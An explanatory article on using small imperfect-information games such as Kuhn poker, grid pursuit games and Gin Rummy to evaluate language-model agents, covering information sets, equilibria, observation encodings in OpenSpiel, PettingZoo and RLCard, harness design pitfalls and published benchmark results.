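# Small games with hidden information as tests for language-model agents

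## What does it mean for a game to hide information?

A game hides information when a player has to choose a move without knowing the full current state of the game. Chess and Go hide nothing, since both players see the whole board. Neither does backgammon, since both players see every dice roll, even though the rolls are random. In poker, each player holds cards that the opponent cannot see, and in Battleship, each player places ships on a grid hidden from the opponent. Game theorists say that chess, Go and backgammon have perfect information, and that poker and Battleship have imperfect information.

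Researchers use games with imperfect information to test language models, the programs behind chatbots, which read and produce text. The *environment* is the program that holds the rules and the true position, accepts moves, and returns observations and rewards. The *harness* is the software between the environment and the model. It writes the prompt, reads a move out of the reply, and handles replies that contain no legal move. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) uses the term *LM agent* for a language model placed in a game through a fixed interface, which consists of the prompts, the parser that extracts the action, and the setup that runs the model. The same model with a different prompt is therefore a different LM agent and may play differently.

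### Kuhn poker

One very small game is enough to explain most of the vocabulary. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn reduced poker to a game he could solve completely. Ordinary poker has 2,598,960 possible five-card hands, while Kuhn's game uses only three cards, which players now usually call the jack, queen and king, with the king highest.

Each of the two players puts one unit into the pot and draws one card. The third card stays face down. Player 1 either checks (adds nothing) or bets one more unit. A player facing a bet either calls (matches it) or folds (gives up the pot). Only five betting sequences are possible.

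| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| check | check | | higher card wins 1 |
| check | bet | fold | player 2 wins 1 |
| check | bet | call | higher card wins 2 |
| bet | fold | | player 1 wins 1 |
| bet | call | | higher card wins 2 |

There are six ways to deal the cards, so the whole game contains thirty possible plays.

### What a player cannot tell apart

The *state* of a game is everything true of it at a given moment, including what no player can see. In Kuhn poker, the state is the position of all three cards and the betting so far. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019) represents a state as a history, the sequence of all actions since the start, and counts the deal as the action of a special player called chance.

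An *observation* is the information a player receives from the environment at one moment. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) splits each observation into a private part and a public part. In Kuhn poker, a player's own card is private, while the checks and bets are public, and each player knows that the other has seen them too.

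Now suppose that player 1 holds the queen and checks, and player 2 bets. Two states fit everything player 1 has seen:

- Player 2 holds the jack, and the king lies face down. Calling wins 2.
- Player 2 holds the king, and the jack lies face down. Calling loses 2.

Folding loses 1 in both. Player 1 also has the same record in both: I drew the queen, I checked, my opponent bet. These two states make up one *information set*, the set of all situations a player cannot tell apart given everything they have seen and done. In the notation of Kovařík and colleagues, *s*(*h*) is the player's record after history *h*, and the information set for a record *s* is {*h* : *s*(*h*) = *s*}.

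A player has to use the same strategy in every state in an information set. It can randomise between calling and folding, but it has no basis for calling more often when its opponent holds the jack than when they hold the king. An LM agent that did so over many hands would somehow be getting information about the hidden card.

Moves can be hidden as well as cards. Lanctot and colleagues illustrate this with a version of rock, paper, scissors in which one player writes a choice on paper and lays it face down before the other chooses. Although the players act in turn, the second player cannot tell which of three states the game is in, so the game is strategically the same as the simultaneous version.

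### The latest observation and the full record

When player 2 bets, player 1's newest observation is the bet. Player 1 saw its queen earlier, when the cards were dealt. A player that acted only on the newest observation would have to decide whether to call without knowing its own card.

Kovařík and colleagues define a player's information state as the full sequence of its own observations and actions since the game began. A player has *perfect recall* if it never loses information it once had. Formally, all the histories in any one of its information sets must contain the same sequence of that player's earlier information sets and actions. Theorists usually assume perfect recall, which is natural for human players since, as Kovařík and colleagues remark, no real-world game can make people forget something they have learned.

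A harness can easily cause an LM agent to lose information it has already seen. A language model normally carries nothing from one call to the next except the text that the harness puts in the prompt. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard approach as asking the model for a move based on the observations and actions seen so far. If a harness supplies only the current position, the LM agent no longer has the full record that the rules entitle it to. The omission is easy to spot in Kuhn poker, where the record consists of a card and at most two moves. It is harder to spot in Gin Rummy, where a discard that the opponent picked up many turns ago may be the best clue to the opponent's hand.

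### Beliefs, policies and equilibrium

A *belief* is a probability distribution over the hidden part of the state. Right after the deal, a player holding the queen should think the opponent is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. If the opponent bets, that is evidence about which card they hold, and a player with some idea of how the opponent bets can use Bayes' rule to update this belief.

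A *best response* is an action or policy that maximises expected payoff against a given belief or opponent. When player 1 holds the queen and faces a bet, the best response depends on the probability *p* that player 2 holds the jack. Calling is worth 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2 on average, while folding is worth −1, so calling is better when *p* is above 1/4 and folding when it is below. At exactly 1/4 both actions are best responses, so a scorer who accepts only one will wrongly mark the other as an error.

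A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action at each information set. The probabilities matter in Kuhn poker because an opponent can exploit fixed habits. If player 2 bets only with the king after player 1 checks, player 1 can save a unit by folding whenever they hold the queen and face a bet. If player 2 also bets with every jack, player 1's queen is the better card half the time, so calling breaks even on average, while folding loses 1. Player 2 does best to bluff with the jack sometimes, at a rate player 1 can't exploit.

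An *equilibrium* is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Kuhn found every equilibrium of this game. Player 2 has only one equilibrium policy. After a check, it always bets the king, never bets the queen, and bets the jack one time in three. Facing a bet, it always calls with the king, calls with the queen one time in three, and never calls with the jack. Player 1 has many equilibrium policies, one for each value of *g* from 0 to 1, where *g* is the probability that it opens with a bet when holding the king. It opens with a bet on the jack with probability *g*/3 and always checks the queen. If it checks and player 2 bets, it always calls with the king, calls with the queen with probability (1 + *g*)/3, and always folds the jack.

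The value of the game follows by hand. With *g* = 0, player 1 always checks at first, and its average results are these:

| Player 1's card | Player 2's card | Average result for player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| jack | queen | −1 |
| jack | king | −1 |
| queen | jack | +2/3 |
| queen | king | −4/3 |
| king | jack | +4/3 |
| king | queen | +1 |

The third row shows how the values are calculated. Player 2 checks the jack two times in three, and player 1 wins 1. Player 2 bluffs the remaining third of the time, and player 1 then calls one time in three for +2 and folds two times in three for −1, which averages to zero. Player 1's average for the row is therefore 2/3. The six rows add up to −1/3, and since the deals are equally likely, player 1's expected result is one sixth of that, or −1/18 of a unit per hand.

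An LM agent that plays perfectly from the first seat will therefore lose slowly to a perfect opponent, so evaluators comparing agents have to let them swap seats. The game also has a family of solutions, so player 1 can play optimally whether it never bluffs with the jack or bluffs with it a third of the time. If two agents that differ in this way are scored by their distance from one computed equilibrium, at least one of them will be marked down. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge that five of the eight properties they score depend on the particular equilibrium they computed.

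In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy guarantees the best worst-case result, as Lanctot and colleagues note. It may not win by as much as possible against a weak opponent.

### Imperfect and incomplete information

*Imperfect information* and *incomplete information* have different meanings. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses *imperfect information* for games in which some moves are invisible or players do not fully know the state, as in poker. *Incomplete information* means that a player does not know some facts that define the game, such as the other players' payoffs or types. The survey's examples are auctions, where bidders typically do not know what the item is worth to their rivals, and games against opponents of unknown skill. Kuhn poker has imperfect but complete information because both players know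 the deck, the rules and every payoff, and the only thing each player does not know is which of the other two cards the opponent holds.

Tests of LM agents can blur this distinction. A prompt that leaves out part of the scoring accidentally makes the information incomplete. An unfamiliar opponent has a similar effect, because what a player should believe about the hidden card depends on how that opponent bets. As a benchmark, Kingston and colleagues compute the belief that would be correct if the opponent played the equilibrium. This belief is exact for only one of their four opponents. Another bets whatever card it holds, so its bets give no evidence about the card, and a player with the queen who knew this would still think the jack and the king equally likely. A stated belief that differs from the benchmark could in principle be more accurate for the actual opponent.

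### Why evaluators choose small games

Kuhn shrank poker because solving it took too much computation, and he judged that the small version kept many of the essential features of the full game. Kingston and colleagues use small games with language models for much the same reason, since the correct answer can be computed at every decision while the player still faces real uncertainty. They also want games with several moves, because a single simultaneous choice does not test whether a player can carry a belief forward and revise it.

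Exact rules also let the environment decide, without a human judge, whether a move was legal and who won. Tests need many hands because a bad decision in a card game can still win the hand, but small games run quickly. *RLCard* (Zha, Lai and colleagues, 2019) reports that a million games of Leduc poker between random players took about 205 seconds on one processor core. Leduc poker uses six cards, with one private card for each player, one shared card and two rounds of betting. An LM agent is far slower because every decision needs a call to the model, but a hand of Kuhn poker never takes more than three decisions.

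The number of information sets is a common measure of a game's size. In Kuhn poker, each player can hold any of three cards and can face two kinds of decision, which makes six information sets per player and twelve in all. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) reports exact counts for 18 games, obtained by having a program walk through every possible play. For larger games, the documentation of DATA Lab's *RLCard* gives estimates to roughly the nearest power of ten.

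| Game (two players) | Information sets | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 | Li and colleagues, exact |
| Leduc poker | 936 | Li and colleagues, exact |
| Liar's Dice, one six-sided die each | 24,576 | Li and colleagues, exact |
| Goofspiel (a bidding game), five cards each | 347,810 | Li and colleagues, exact |
| Limit Texas hold'em | about 10^14 | DATA Lab, estimate |
| Gin Rummy | about 10^52 | DATA Lab, estimate |

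The estimates are rough. DATA Lab estimates that Leduc poker has 10^2 information sets, though the exact count is much closer to 10^3. An error of that size makes no practical difference for Gin Rummy, because a computer that visited a billion information sets per second would need about 10^43 seconds to visit them all.

The sets are also larger. Each set in Kuhn poker contains two states, while a Gin Rummy player who sees their own ten cards and one face-up card faces about 1.1 billion possible opposing hands, before counting the order of the undealt cards.

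Gin Rummy is small only in that two people can play it with an ordinary deck. Its rules are exact and it is easy to repeat, but nobody can compute its optimum by working through every possible play. Li and colleagues put the limit of their exact calculations at about 350,000 information sets. Beyond that limit, evaluators can't calculate exact *exploitability*, which is how much more than the game's equilibrium value a best-responding opponent could win from a policy. For their larger games, Zha and colleagues used results against other players instead, and warned that doing well against random opponents is not enough to judge an algorithm.

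### Three toolkits

Evaluators rarely program these games from scratch. *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020) introduced the PettingZoo library, whose multi-agent environments share one Python interface. In its underlying model, the Agent Environment Cycle, agents act one after another. PettingZoo uses the RLCard package, which specialises in card games. DATA Lab, a research group at Rice and Texas A&M universities, develops RLCard with outside contributors, one of whom wrote its Gin Rummy environment.

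OpenSpiel, developed mainly by DeepMind, combines games with algorithms for solving them. Kingston and colleagues took both the games and the equilibrium policies from it, so a gap between an LM agent and the reference could not come from slight differences in the rules. All three toolkits supply the environment, but the harness, which determines what the model reads, has to be built separately.

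## How is a grid pursuit game built, and what does each player see?

In a grid pursuit game, players move between the cells of a board and one side tries to catch the other. A player usually sees only the cells around it. A hidden evader can move every turn, so what a player has seen goes out of date, whereas the hidden card in Kuhn poker stays the same for the whole hand.

### PettingZoo's Pursuit

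By default, PettingZoo's *Pursuit* puts 8 pursuers and 30 evaders on a 16 by 16 grid with an obstacle in the centre. The players control only the pursuers. A game runs like this:

1. The environment puts everyone in random positions.
2. Each pursuer receives an observation and chooses to move up, down, left or right, or to stay.
3. The evaders move at random.
4. If pursuers fully surround an evader, the environment removes it.
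5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the pursuers have caught every evader or 500 cycles have passed.

Each pursuer receives 5 for helping to surround and capture an evader and 0.01 for touching one, and loses 0.1 at every step. One capture therefore offsets the penalty for 50 steps, while it takes ten touches to offset the penalty for one step. By default, the environment shares rewards among all the pursuers, so a high reward does not show that a particular pursuer contributed.

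The setting *n_catch*, the number of pursuers needed for a capture, applies only if the evaluator turns off the surrounding rule. The default is 2, so two pursuers then catch an evader by standing on top of it.

The current version, pursuit-v5, has the same default settings as v4. It adds a function that returns the full map, whereas the v4 code in PettingZoo returns only each pursuer's own view.

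### What a pursuer sees

Each pursuer sees a 7 by 7 window centred on itself, encoded as three layers of numbers. One layer marks walls, another counts the allies in each cell, and the third counts the opponents. When the window lies fully inside the grid, it covers 49 of the 256 cells, or about 19%.

Near an edge, part of the window lies outside the grid. A pursuer in a corner sees only 16 cells, about 6% of the grid. The average over all positions is about 39 cells, or 15%.

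The eight pursuers can't see the whole grid by spreading out, either. If the rows and columns are numbered from 0 to 15, there are nine cells whose row and column are each 0, 7 or 14. No seven-by-seven window can contain two of these cells, so seeing the whole grid would take at least nine pursuers.

The hidden information hardly matters early in the game, because with 30 evaders in random positions, a full window contains about six of them on average. It matters most once only one evader is left, when an interior pursuer has roughly a one in five chance of seeing it.

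The full-map state has the same three layers, but for all 256 cells. PettingZoo recommends it for methods that train with the whole map but give each pursuer only its own window during play. A harness that put this state in an LM agent's prompt would reveal all the hidden information.

The evaders in Pursuit move at random, without fleeing or guessing where the pursuers will look, so the game tests whether pursuers can coordinate when each sees only part of the map, not how they play against a thinking opponent. In game theory, the evaders count as part of chance, like the deal in Kuhn poker. If a pursuer saw an evader three moves ago, the evader must now be within three moves of that spot, an area of up to 25 cells, and random movement makes the nearer cells more likely. If the evader were trying to escape, the farther cells might be more likely, and the pursuer would need some idea of how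 the evader chooses its moves.

In MAgent2's *Adversarial Pursuit*, both the predators and the prey are players. By default, there are 25 predators and 50 prey on a 45 by 45 map, and a prey loses a point whenever a predator tags it.

### POSGGym's Pursuit Evasion

POSGGym's *Pursuit Evasion* has two players, a pursuer and an evader. The evader tries to reach a goal on the other side of a grid that has many walls and is 16 by 16 by default. The pursuer catches the evader by seeing it or by landing on the same cell. The evader scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 if the pursuer catches it, and the pursuer's score is the negative of the evader's. By default, an episode stops after 100 steps.

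The evader's goal works like a private card, since chance picks it at the beginning and only the evader sees it. The pursuer knows that the goal is somewhere on the opposite side from the evader's start.

At every step, each player receives:

- four yes-or-no answers about whether there is a wall in each neighbouring cell
- whether it sees the other player, in a cone reaching up to 12 cells ahead
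- whether it hears the other player, which happens within a distance of 2 in any direction
- both players' starting coordinates
- the goal's coordinates for the evader, and a blank (0, 0) for the pursuer.

The coordinates never change during an episode, so all new information comes from the six yes-or-no answers. Neither player receives its own current position. Moves are deterministic, so a player can work out where it is if it knows its starting position, the direction it first faced, and every move it has made. An LM agent whose harness drops old moves may lose track of its own position as well as its opponent's.

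Under the capture rule, the game ends as soon as the pursuer sees the evader, so the pursuer's sight observation is always "no" while play continues. The pursuer has to search using the walls, an occasional sound, and its expectations about the evader's route. The evader can see the pursuer without ending the game.

By default, the evader earns 0.01 each time it gets closer to its goal than it has been before, and the pursuer loses the same amount. If a harness reported rewards after every move, it would accidentally give the pursuer extra information about when the evader was making progress.

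### One position, two observations

Suppose that, under POSGGym's rules, the evader is at (5, 6) and the pursuer is at (9, 6). Both face east along a clear corridor, so the pursuer has its back to the evader. The two players would receive these observations:

| | Evader | Pursuer |
|---|---|---|
| Wall to the north | yes | yes |
| Wall to the south | yes | no |
| Wall to the east | no | no |
| Wall to the west | no | no |
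| Sees the other player | yes | no |
| Hears the other player | no | no |
| Evader's start | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Pursuer's start | (8, 8) | (8, 8) |
| Evader's goal | (13, 14) | (0, 0), meaning blank |

The evader learns that the pursuer is ahead, but not how far. The evader hears nothing, so the pursuer must be more than 2 and at most 12 cells away. A harness that reported this as "the pursuer is at (9, 6)" would give the evader information the environment does not provide.

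The pursuer's information set contains this position and many others, including some where the evader is around a corner or already near its goal. The pursuer would win immediately if it looked west, but its observation gives it no reason to.

### Choosing what to show

A player that sees more of the grid doesn't always play better. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SwarmBench, a set of grid tasks in which a separate language model controls each agent. In the pursuit task, the prey follows a fixed rule, moving two cells per round towards places with fewer agents and walls. Agents catch it when they or walls fill all four neighbouring cells. Widening each agent's view from 3 by 3 cells to 5 by 5 improved pursuit with Gemini 2.0 Flash, but widening it to 7 by 7 added little. Ruan and colleagues suggest that a larger view can make the important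 cells harder to pick out.

The model mattered far more. With 5 by 5 windows, o4-mini averaged 9.6 captures in 100 rounds and Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 0.6.

In the pursuit game of *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026), a player sees a cell only if no view-blocking obstacle crosses the straight line to it. PettingZoo's description of Pursuit mentions no such rule for its obstacle. One pursuer in the 2026 game flies above the buildings and has a wide view. Its partner travels at the evader's height and sees less, but it can look into places hidden from above, and only it can catch the evader. The two therefore have good reason to share what they see.

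In SwarmBench, each agent receives its own position and a window labeled with map coordinates. PettingZoo's three observation layers contain no coordinates, so if a pursuer reported an evader two cells to its left, an ally could not locate the evader from that report without knowing the pursuer's position.

**Memory.** The harness in *Represented but Not Used* (2026), a study of navigation on a partly hidden grid, keeps a running list of every cell the agent has confirmed as free or blocked. The list contains no information beyond the full record of observations, but it saves the model from reconstructing the map. By default, SwarmBench shows agents only the last five rounds. Ruan and colleagues saw its agents lose track of places they had found earlier and noted that the short memory could be the cause. Such a failure may reflect the harness more than the model's reasoning. Old sightings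 also become unreliable when the evader moves, so a useful memory needs to record when the agent made each one.

Allies' messages help only if they contain something the receiver can't already see. *Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models* (Turkcan, 2026) tested SwarmBench's pursuit task with eight agents on a 12 by 12 grid. The agents averaged 1.12 captures per episode with messages that assigned moves, and 1.16 when the harness withheld them. Turkcan explains that each agent's window of the grid already showed what it needed.

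That explanation is plausible even though a 5 by 5 window covers at most 17% of the grid, because SwarmBench delivers messages only to agents inside the sender's window. Sender and receiver are therefore at most two rows and two columns apart, and away from the edges their windows share at least 9 of 25 cells. The result is weak evidence about games where a distant scout can report to the whole team. In a traffic simulation where a blockage was not visible from intersections upstream, messages cut the average delay by 23.6 seconds per person in ten severe scenarios.

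**Text grid or coordinate list.** A harness can draw the window in characters, showing an evader two places to the left of the player, or state that the evader is at (4, 8). The model has to keep track of rows and columns to read the drawing, and compare numbers to use the list. *Lost in Aggregation* (Jiang, Luo and Meng, 2026) compared four formats on small, fully visible mazes. The three models it tested, including GPT-4o, did best with a list of the open cells' coordinates and far worse with images.

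Drawing the grid as a map may matter less once a model has had help with the task. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) tested a method that adds corrections of earlier mistakes to the prompt. On a 10 by 10 grid, the early success rate was 21% with a drawn map and 15% without one, but the peak rates were 39% and 37%.

The characters used to draw the grid can matter, because models process text in chunks called tokens, and one token may cover several cells. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by making every cell exactly one token.

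A model may favour one direction, which can help or hurt its results depending on the map. Ruan and colleagues saw Claude 3.5 Haiku agents drift towards one side and neglect the prey. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026), an early preference for going up led to much longer routes. Evaluators can check for this bias by rotating or reflecting the map. Arghal and colleagues did so with GPT-OSS-20B on fully visible grids and found no significant change in its play.

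### Language models as team planners

*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026) used language models as commanders of robot teams. The simulation takes place in a continuous flat arena, not on a grid. Four defending robots protect a region against one to four attackers. Every three or five simulated seconds, each team's model gives every robot a role.

Defenders can guard the region's edge, scout, neutralise an attacker or capture it. A single robot can neutralise an attacker but is then out for the rest of the game, while capturing one takes at least two robots, all of which stay in play. Attackers can advance or evade. Each commander sees its own team in full, but sees opponents only within its robots' combined field of view. The defending commander also sees how long ago its robots last observed each part of the arena.

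Conventional control software, rather than the models, plans each robot's path and works to avoid collisions. Acharya and colleagues therefore tested how the models choose roles and targets, and their results provide little evidence about whether a model can move a piece around a map. Dividing the work this way can greatly affect performance. In maze tests by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o's success rose by up to 92 percentage points when a program walked the corridors and backed out of dead ends, leaving the model to choose only at junctions.

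They ran 40 games per model at each planning interval. Their baseline was a short set of rules that sends the defenders nearest to visible attackers to engage them and keeps the rest on guard. These are the results with a new plan every three seconds:

| Commander | Captures per game | Neutralisations per game | Games with a breach | Unfinished games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.03 | 0.10 | 35% | 16 of 40 |
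| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 55% | 7 of 40 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.35 | 0.60 | 20% | 25 of 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 0.05 | 27.5% | 13 of 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 1.13 | 55% | 0 of 40 |
| Fixed rules | 1.00 | 0.03 | 30% | 12 of 40 |

Acharya and colleagues left a sixth model, Qwen3 30B, out of their comparison because it so often broke the required reply format.

GPT-5 Nano had the lowest breach rate, but most of its games ran out of time. Attackers broke through in 8 of the 15 games that finished, compared with 12 of 28 for the fixed rules. Holding out for the full minute may count as a successful defence, but the same model also commanded the attackers, so a low breach rate could come from a cautious attack as much as from a good defence. Playing every defender against the same attackers would have separated these two explanations.

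The prompt also appears to misstate the payoffs. It describes a capture as worth 2 points more than neutralising an attacker, but the scoring rules award 2 points for a capture and 1 for neutralising an attacker. A commander that favoured captures may have been responding sensibly to the misstated payoffs.

Acharya and colleagues conclude that a language model can be an effective commander, but their results show only that most of the models gave usable orders without special training. None clearly outperformed a few untuned rules. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so stronger ones might do better.

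In a second experiment, three of the models also had to recognise hostile drones from pictures. The models almost never attacked birds, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sent robots after harmless civilian drones 134 times in 80 games. Those mistakes come at least partly from misreading images, a different problem from reasoning about an opponent they can't see.

### A grid with noise and change

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), the model chooses every move and has no opponent. It has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door, typically within 200 steps. It sees a 5 by 5 window, its energy and score, its recent actions and a log of notable events.

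The environment makes this difficult in several ways:

- Up to 20% of the cells in view may be misreported, and up to 10% of moves fail at the base rate.
- Up to 20% of cells have no fixed contents until the player spends energy to measure them.
- Special tiles have undisclosed effects, and hazards can spread.
- Conditions change every 25 steps, the player teleports every 50, and its own abilities change at step 100.

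The player can also spend energy to widen its view for one step. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka ran 50 games per model on each grid size, with these success rates:

| Model | 6 by 6 | 8 by 8 | 10 by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3, which ran without extended reasoning, clearly did worst. It used much of its energy early by trying out tiles. Many of the other gaps are too small to rank the models, because a success rate near 50% over 50 games has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

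There is no baseline from a scripted player or a person, so it is hard to say how good 50% is. Even perfect play might not reach 100%. The default map contains only two key fragments, so the third has to come from a special tile or an unmeasured cell. A special tile produces a fragment half the time if the player has enough energy. On a map with two special tiles and no unmeasured cells, a perfect player would find a third fragment in at most 75% of games.

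Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that some models worked out unstated goals, such as finishing quickly. On the smallest grid, for example, GPT-5 mini averaged 23 steps in the games it won, compared with 35 for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5 mini won fewer games, and it may have won mainly the easy ones, which would lower its average.

They also varied one difficulty at a time, and some results looked surprising. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the environment teleported it every ten steps, and moderate noise seemed to help it. But each result comes from five games, so one game changes the win rate by 20 percentage points.

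None of those tests varied the size of the window. The limited view may hardly matter on the smallest grid. The outer cells are always walls, which leaves a 4 by 4 interior if the stated size includes them. A player on any of the four central cells can see that whole interior, so failures there must come largely from the other difficulties. On the 10 by 10 grid, the window covers at most 25 of the 64 interior cells, but longer routes also expose the player to more changes and hazards.

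Playing the same maps with everything visible would help to separate these causes. Arghal and colleagues used fully visible grids in their study partly because language-model agents, including frontier models, did poorly when part of the grid was hidden, often retracing their steps needlessly. When the whole grid is visible, the player doesn't have to remember old cells, update beliefs or decide when to explore, so the drop in success from the visible version to the hidden one would measure how much harder the hidden cells make the game.

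## How is Gin Rummy built as an environment, and what does each player see?

In Gin Rummy, each player holds ten cards that the other cannot see. On each turn, a player draws one card and discards one. The opponent always sees the discard, but sees the drawn card only if it came from the discard pile. A player who keeps track of these cards can therefore learn a good deal about the other hand.

### The rules

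Two players use an ordinary 52-card deck and try to arrange their cards into *melds*. A meld is either a set (three or four cards of the same rank) or a run (three or more consecutive cards of one suit, with the ace low). A card can belong to only one meld at a time. Cards outside any meld are *deadwood*. An ace counts 1 point, a face card 10, and any other card its number.

Magnus and McLeod, in *Gin Rummy*, give the usual rules:

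1. The dealer gives each player ten cards and turns up the next card to start the discard pile. The remaining cards form the stock, face down.
2. On each turn, a player takes the top card of either pile and then discards one card face up.
3. A player left with at most 10 points of deadwood may *knock*, which ends the hand. The opponent may then *lay off* cards, adding them to the knocker's melds to reduce their own deadwood.
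4. A player left with no deadwood may go *gin*. The opponent then can't lay off any cards.
5. If the stock runs down to two cards and nobody has ended the hand, it is void.

A knocker with less deadwood than the opponent scores the difference. If the opponent has the same amount or less, they *undercut* the knocker and score the difference plus 10. Gin earns 20 points plus the opponent's deadwood. Players deal new hands until one of them reaches 100 points. Some groups use larger bonuses, such as 20 or 25 for an undercut.

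Knocking is therefore a gamble on the opponent's hidden hand. A player who knocks with 9 points of deadwood gains 21 points if the opponent holds 30, but the opponent gains 15 if they hold only 4.

RLCard, the library that PettingZoo's version is built on, uses a different deal in which the starting player receives 11 cards and begins by discarding one, so there is no turned-up card. Each game is a single hand rather than a match to 100 points.

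### How many hands could the opponent hold?

Each player sees eleven cards before making a first decision. Under RLCard's deal, the first player sees their own eleven, and the second sees their own ten and the first discard. That leaves 41 unseen cards, ten of which form the opponent's hand:

C(41, 10) = 41! / (10! × 31!) = 1,121,099,408

The other 31 cards are in the stock, in an unknown order. With every possible order counted as well, the player's information set contains about 9 × 10^42 states. Play gives no evidence about the order of the stock, so a player can learn only about which cards the opponent holds.

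Some of the evidence about the opponent's hand is certain. A card that the opponent takes from the discard pile stays in their hand until they discard it. The opponent doesn't have any card that has just been discarded or that the player draws. In an example from Gin Rummy Palace's *The Opponent’s Hand in Gin Rummy*, the opponent has kept three cards from the discard pile, and their other seven are among 31 that the player has not seen. That leaves C(31, 7), or about 2.6 million, possible hands, compared with about 44 million if all ten cards were unknown.

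Other evidence depends on how the opponent plays. Taking a seven suggests that the opponent holds other sevens, or nearby cards of the same suit. Refusing or discarding a seven suggests that they don't. None of this applies to an opponent who moves at random, which is one reason random opponents make a poor test of inference.

Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, built a much more predictable opponent. It follows fixed rules and takes the top discard only when doing so lowers its deadwood. A player who knew this rule could conclude that every discard the opponent took had lowered its deadwood.

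### The cards as rows of ones and zeros

PettingZoo's current version of *Gin Rummy*, gin_rummy_v4, represents the cards as a grid with one column for each card in the deck. The columns are numbered from 0 to 51, in the order spades, hearts, diamonds, clubs, and from ace to king within each suit. For example, the nine of hearts is in column 21.

Suppose a player has just drawn the king of diamonds from the stock and now holds these eleven cards:

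- a run: 4♠ 5♠ 6♠
- a set: 9♥ 9♦ 9♣
- unmatched cards: A♥ 3♥ 2♦ 3♣ K♦

The opponent took the eight of clubs from the discard pile a few turns ago, and has just discarded the jack of hearts. By default, the player receives four rows:

| Row | Meaning | Cards | Columns containing a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Player's hand | the eleven cards above | 3, 4, 5, 13, 15, 21, 27, 34, 38, 41, 47 |
| 1 | Top discard | J♥ | 23 |
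| 2 | Rest of the discard pile | Q♠ K♥ 7♦ 10♦ | 11, 25, 32, 35 |
| 3 | Opponent's known cards | 8♣ | 46 |

The other 191 entries are zeros. The player has not seen the remaining 35 cards, nine of which are in the opponent's hand, so there are C(35, 9), or about 70.6 million, possible hands.

If the opponent takes discards only to form or extend melds, the player can narrow down the opponent's possible hands further. The player holds the nine of clubs, so any run that contains the opponent's eight of clubs must also contain the six and seven. Otherwise, the eight must be in a set with at least two other eights. About 14.8 million hands, or 21% of the possible ones, meet one of these conditions, and the player can rule out the rest only if the assumption about the opponent is right.

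With row 3, the player doesn't need to remember the pickup, but the four rows don't contain the full record of play. Every card in row 2 was once the top discard, and the next player drew from the stock instead of taking it. The row doesn't show who discarded each card, so the player can't tell from this observation alone whether the opponent discarded the queen of spades or declined to take it.

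An LM agent needs the history of draws and discards to recover that evidence. GameLab's *Gin Rummy*, a separate text-based test for language models, includes this history in its prompt.

### An option with a misleading name

gin_rummy_v4 has an option called *opponents_hand_visible*, which is off by default. Despite its name, it doesn't show the opponent's hand. It adds a fifth row that PettingZoo labels "unknown cards". In RLCard, which constructs the rows, this one marks the stock and the unseen part of the opponent's hand together. In the example, it would contain 35 ones, for the opponent's nine unseen cards and the 26 cards in the stock, with nothing to tell them apart.

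The player could already have worked this out. Each card belongs to exactly one of the five rows, so in every column:

row 4 = 1 − (row 0 + row 1 + row 2 + row 3)

The extra row might still help an LM agent by saving it the work of listing the unseen cards. But a researcher who switched the option on to measure the value of seeing the opponent's hand would be measuring something else, and might wrongly conclude that the hand was not worth knowing if play did not improve. To test that value, Kelidari and colleagues added the opponent's real hand as an extra row.

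They also describe the four default rows differently from PettingZoo. They list the player's hand, the top discard, the other discards and the unknown cards, but PettingZoo's source code keeps rows 0 to 3, so the last row should be the opponent's known cards.

The two descriptions contain the same information, since any four of the five rows determine the other one, but the label would matter in a prompt. In the example, the eight of clubs is the only card the player can be sure the opponent holds. If a harness labelled row 3 "unknown cards", it would appear to be the only card the player doesn't know about.

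### Choosing a move

The environment numbers its 110 actions as follows:

| Number | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | score each player's hand after play ends |
| 2 | draw from the stock |
| 3 | take the top discard |
| 4 | declare a dead hand |
| 5 | go gin |
| 6 to 57 | discard a particular card |
| 58 to 109 | discard a particular card and knock |

A normal turn takes two actions, one to draw and one to discard. The action number for a discard is the card's column plus 6, or plus 58 if the player also knocks. The king of diamonds is in column 38, so the player in the example can discard it with action 44, or discard it and knock with action 96.

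Each observation comes with a legal-action mask, a list of 110 ones and zeros. In the example, the mask has twelve ones. Eleven are for discards, one for each card in the hand, and the twelfth is for knocking by discarding the king of diamonds, the only discard that brings the deadwood down to 10 or less.

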